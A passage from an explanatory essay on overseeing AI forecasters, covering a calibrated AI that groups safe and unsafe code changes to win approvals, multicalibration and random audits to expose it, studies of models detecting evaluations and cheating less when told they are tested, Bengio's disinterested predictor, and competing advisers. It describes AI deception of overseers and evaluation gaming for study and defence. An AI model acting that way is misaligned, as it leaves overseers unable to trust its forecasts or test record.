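| 0% | 0 | 40 | Reject |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, yet the studio approves 60 changes and half of them are unsafe. The studio earns zero points, the same as if it had rejected everything. Honest forecasts of 100% and 0% would have earned it 300 points. The studio has no swap regret, because approving and rejecting are equally good when the forecast is 50%. The AI also passes a simple check of its knowledge, because its Brier score of 0.15 is better than the 0.21 that a constant forecast of 30% would score.

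This is an example of *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as an informed sender who commits to a rule for turning observations into messages, and a receiver who draws the right conclusion from each message and then takes the best action. Calibration ensures that half of the changes given a 50% forecast are safe, but the sender can still choose which cases to group together. No calibrated forecaster could get more than 60 approvals here, because at least half of the approved changes must be safe.

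To expose the AI, the overseer needs a way to tell some of the 30 safe changes from the 30 unsafe ones with the same forecast. Suppose 24 of the safe changes and 6 of the unsafe ones come with automated tests. Then, among changes rated at 50%, 80% of those with tests are safe, compared with only 20% of those without. Requiring multicalibration for the group "comes with tests" would rule out the AI's forecasts. With corrected forecasts, the studio would approve only the 30 changes with tests and earn 180 points.

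Tests that use only the forecast can't detect the problem, and neither can tests on groups unrelated to safety. Comparison with a rival model detects it if the rival separates the two kinds of change. Multicalibration guarantees that the studio does about as well as it could with the rules it tested, but that may be much worse than it could do with everything the AI knows.

The studio can also hide its threshold. If the AI thinks every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it expects the studio to approve a change with forecast p with probability p. The expected number of approvals is then the sum of the forecasts, which for any calibrated forecaster equals the number of safe changes, 30, so the AI gains nothing by lumping changes together. But the AI may work out the threshold by watching which changes the studio approves.

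### When a model suspects a test

An overseer may have to rely on a record from before the AI went into use, but a model that can recognize a test may behave differently once in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

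Considering that it might be under test need not change a model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same when their output mentions being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

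Some newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single artificial task.

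In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers connected signs of test awareness inside the model with a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether these choices made the model's behavior better or worse.

The direction of the gap matters because a model's test record can be better or worse than its behavior in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made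 no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

These experiments measured cheating and safety, not forecast accuracy, but the same gap could affect a calibration record. Developers can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that tests a new model on the openings of real conversations with an earlier one. Forecasts allow a more direct remedy. The overseer can choose at random which changes to audit after the AI has rated them, so the AI cannot tell which ones will be audited when it rates them.

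### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to avoid creating forecasters with aims in the first place. Bengio and 15 coauthors propose a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a prior and a fixed dataset. Two requirements are meant to keep it disinterested:

- **Claims are not facts.** If a web page states that a program is safe, the dataset records only that its author claimed so. Whether the program is safe becomes a hidden fact whose probability the predictor must estimate. It therefore learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.
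- **Training ignores consequences.** Nothing in training may reward a predictor for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. Developers may not even choose between versions by comparing their errors in use. They can record new outcomes as ordinary data, but only for a later training run.

The misleading AI above shows why this might work. Lumping safe and unsafe changes together raises its Brier score from 0 to 0.15, so training for accuracy alone would discourage the lumping. Only a reward for approvals could offset the worse score. The second requirement also rules out updating the predictor after every outcome, as the online calibration methods do. An overseer could still adjust the predictions outside the predictor, using a simple correction such as calibeating in code that people can inspect.

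Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

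The bound is useful only if R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many wrong forecasts that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. C should be small because training never rewards harm, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by coincidence. Both arguments are plausible but unproven, and nobody has yet measured R or C for a real system.

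The result also doesn't cover people who misuse the predictor, agents that others build from it, or harms that a single honest mistake could cause, such as the loss of the customer database. There is no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts. The predictor's internal workings might also contain beliefs that its outputs can't express in words, a problem Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

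### Competing advisers

Collina and colleagues accept that every available AI may have its own aims and ask whether competition can protect the user. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the AIs' payoffs, with no negative weights, is close to the user's payoffs plus a constant. For example, a drug company's AI may favor that company's drugs. If every relevant company offers an AI to doctors, these biases can cancel when the payoffs are averaged, even though each AI is badly misaligned.

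Suppose the studio consults two AIs that know which changes are safe. Both care about its payoff, but one also gains 20 points from every approval and the other loses 20. Their average payoff is exactly the studio's:

| | Studio | AI that favors approval | AI that opposes approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 safe and 30 unsafe changes approved | 0 | 1,200 | −1,200 |
| Only the 30 safe changes approved | 300 | 900 | −300 |

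The misleading forecasts can't survive here, because the second AI gains 900 points by revealing which changes are unsafe. The general argument has three steps:

1. If the user earns less than they would with full information, the weighted sum of the AIs' payoffs is also lower than it would be.
2. At least one AI would therefore be better off if the user had full information.
3. That AI can provide the information itself, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

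Step 3 assumes that a single AI can tell the user enough to find the best action. A second theorem needs only approximate information, but requires the user to report their estimates truthfully and to choose between nearly equal actions partly at random. A third theorem covers a user who tries out all the AIs and then works only with the best one. It needs no assumption about how information is distributed, but each AI must commit to its behavior in advance, and a model that behaves differently during a trial breaks that commitment.

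The condition on payoffs is also restrictive. If both AIs gain from approvals, no weighted sum removes the bias. The theorems describe Nash equilibria, so they don't rule out advisers that coordinate.

Experiments suggest that the condition can hold approximately. Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood for the human, and under 100 rephrased versions, which stood for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the rephrased versions matched the first prompt's judgments much better than any single version did. Random differences between rephrasings of one prompt are especially likely to cancel, whereas companies may share a commercial bias. But combinations of models also matched real people's answers to opinion polls better than single models did, across a wide range of questions.

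### How much misalignment an overseer can accept

An overseer might also let the AI make the decisions itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between delegating every possible decision and delegating decisions of a particular kind.

Suppose the studio's AI can identify which changes are safe, and it gains and loses the same points as the studio, plus 4 points for each approval. It still rejects unsafe changes, since approving one would lose it 10 − 4 = 6 points. It approves exactly the 30 safe changes, which gains the studio 300 points. Without the AI's information, the studio's best option would be to reject everything and gain nothing. The AI's bias is harmless here because the 10-point loss from an unsafe change is larger than the 4-point bonus. If a change could gain or lose the studio only 1 point, the AI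 would approve it even if it was unsafe.

Herrmann and colleagues extend Dorst and colleagues' result about total trust to agents with different values. They prove that, under some structural assumptions, it is rational for an overseer to delegate every decision to an AI only if the overseer would agree with all of the AI's strict preferences between actions after learning what the AI believes and wants. This requires nearly perfect alignment.

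For a limited set of decisions, the overseer can also accept disagreement about beliefs. In one example, a person thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains. An AI forecasts 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. The person should let the AI decide whether to buy, whatever the price, even though its forecasts are far too cautious. At 90 cents, the AI never buys, even when rain is certain, but the person wouldn't have bought either.

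The comparison gets harder when an AI has options the overseer lacks, because it may face different decisions. For example, it might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have started. The overseer then has to compare how well they would do on their own problems with how well the AI would do on its own. A capable AI with somewhat different values can do better than a perfectly aligned one with fewer options, but it can also make good decisions in situations the overseer would have been better off avoiding.
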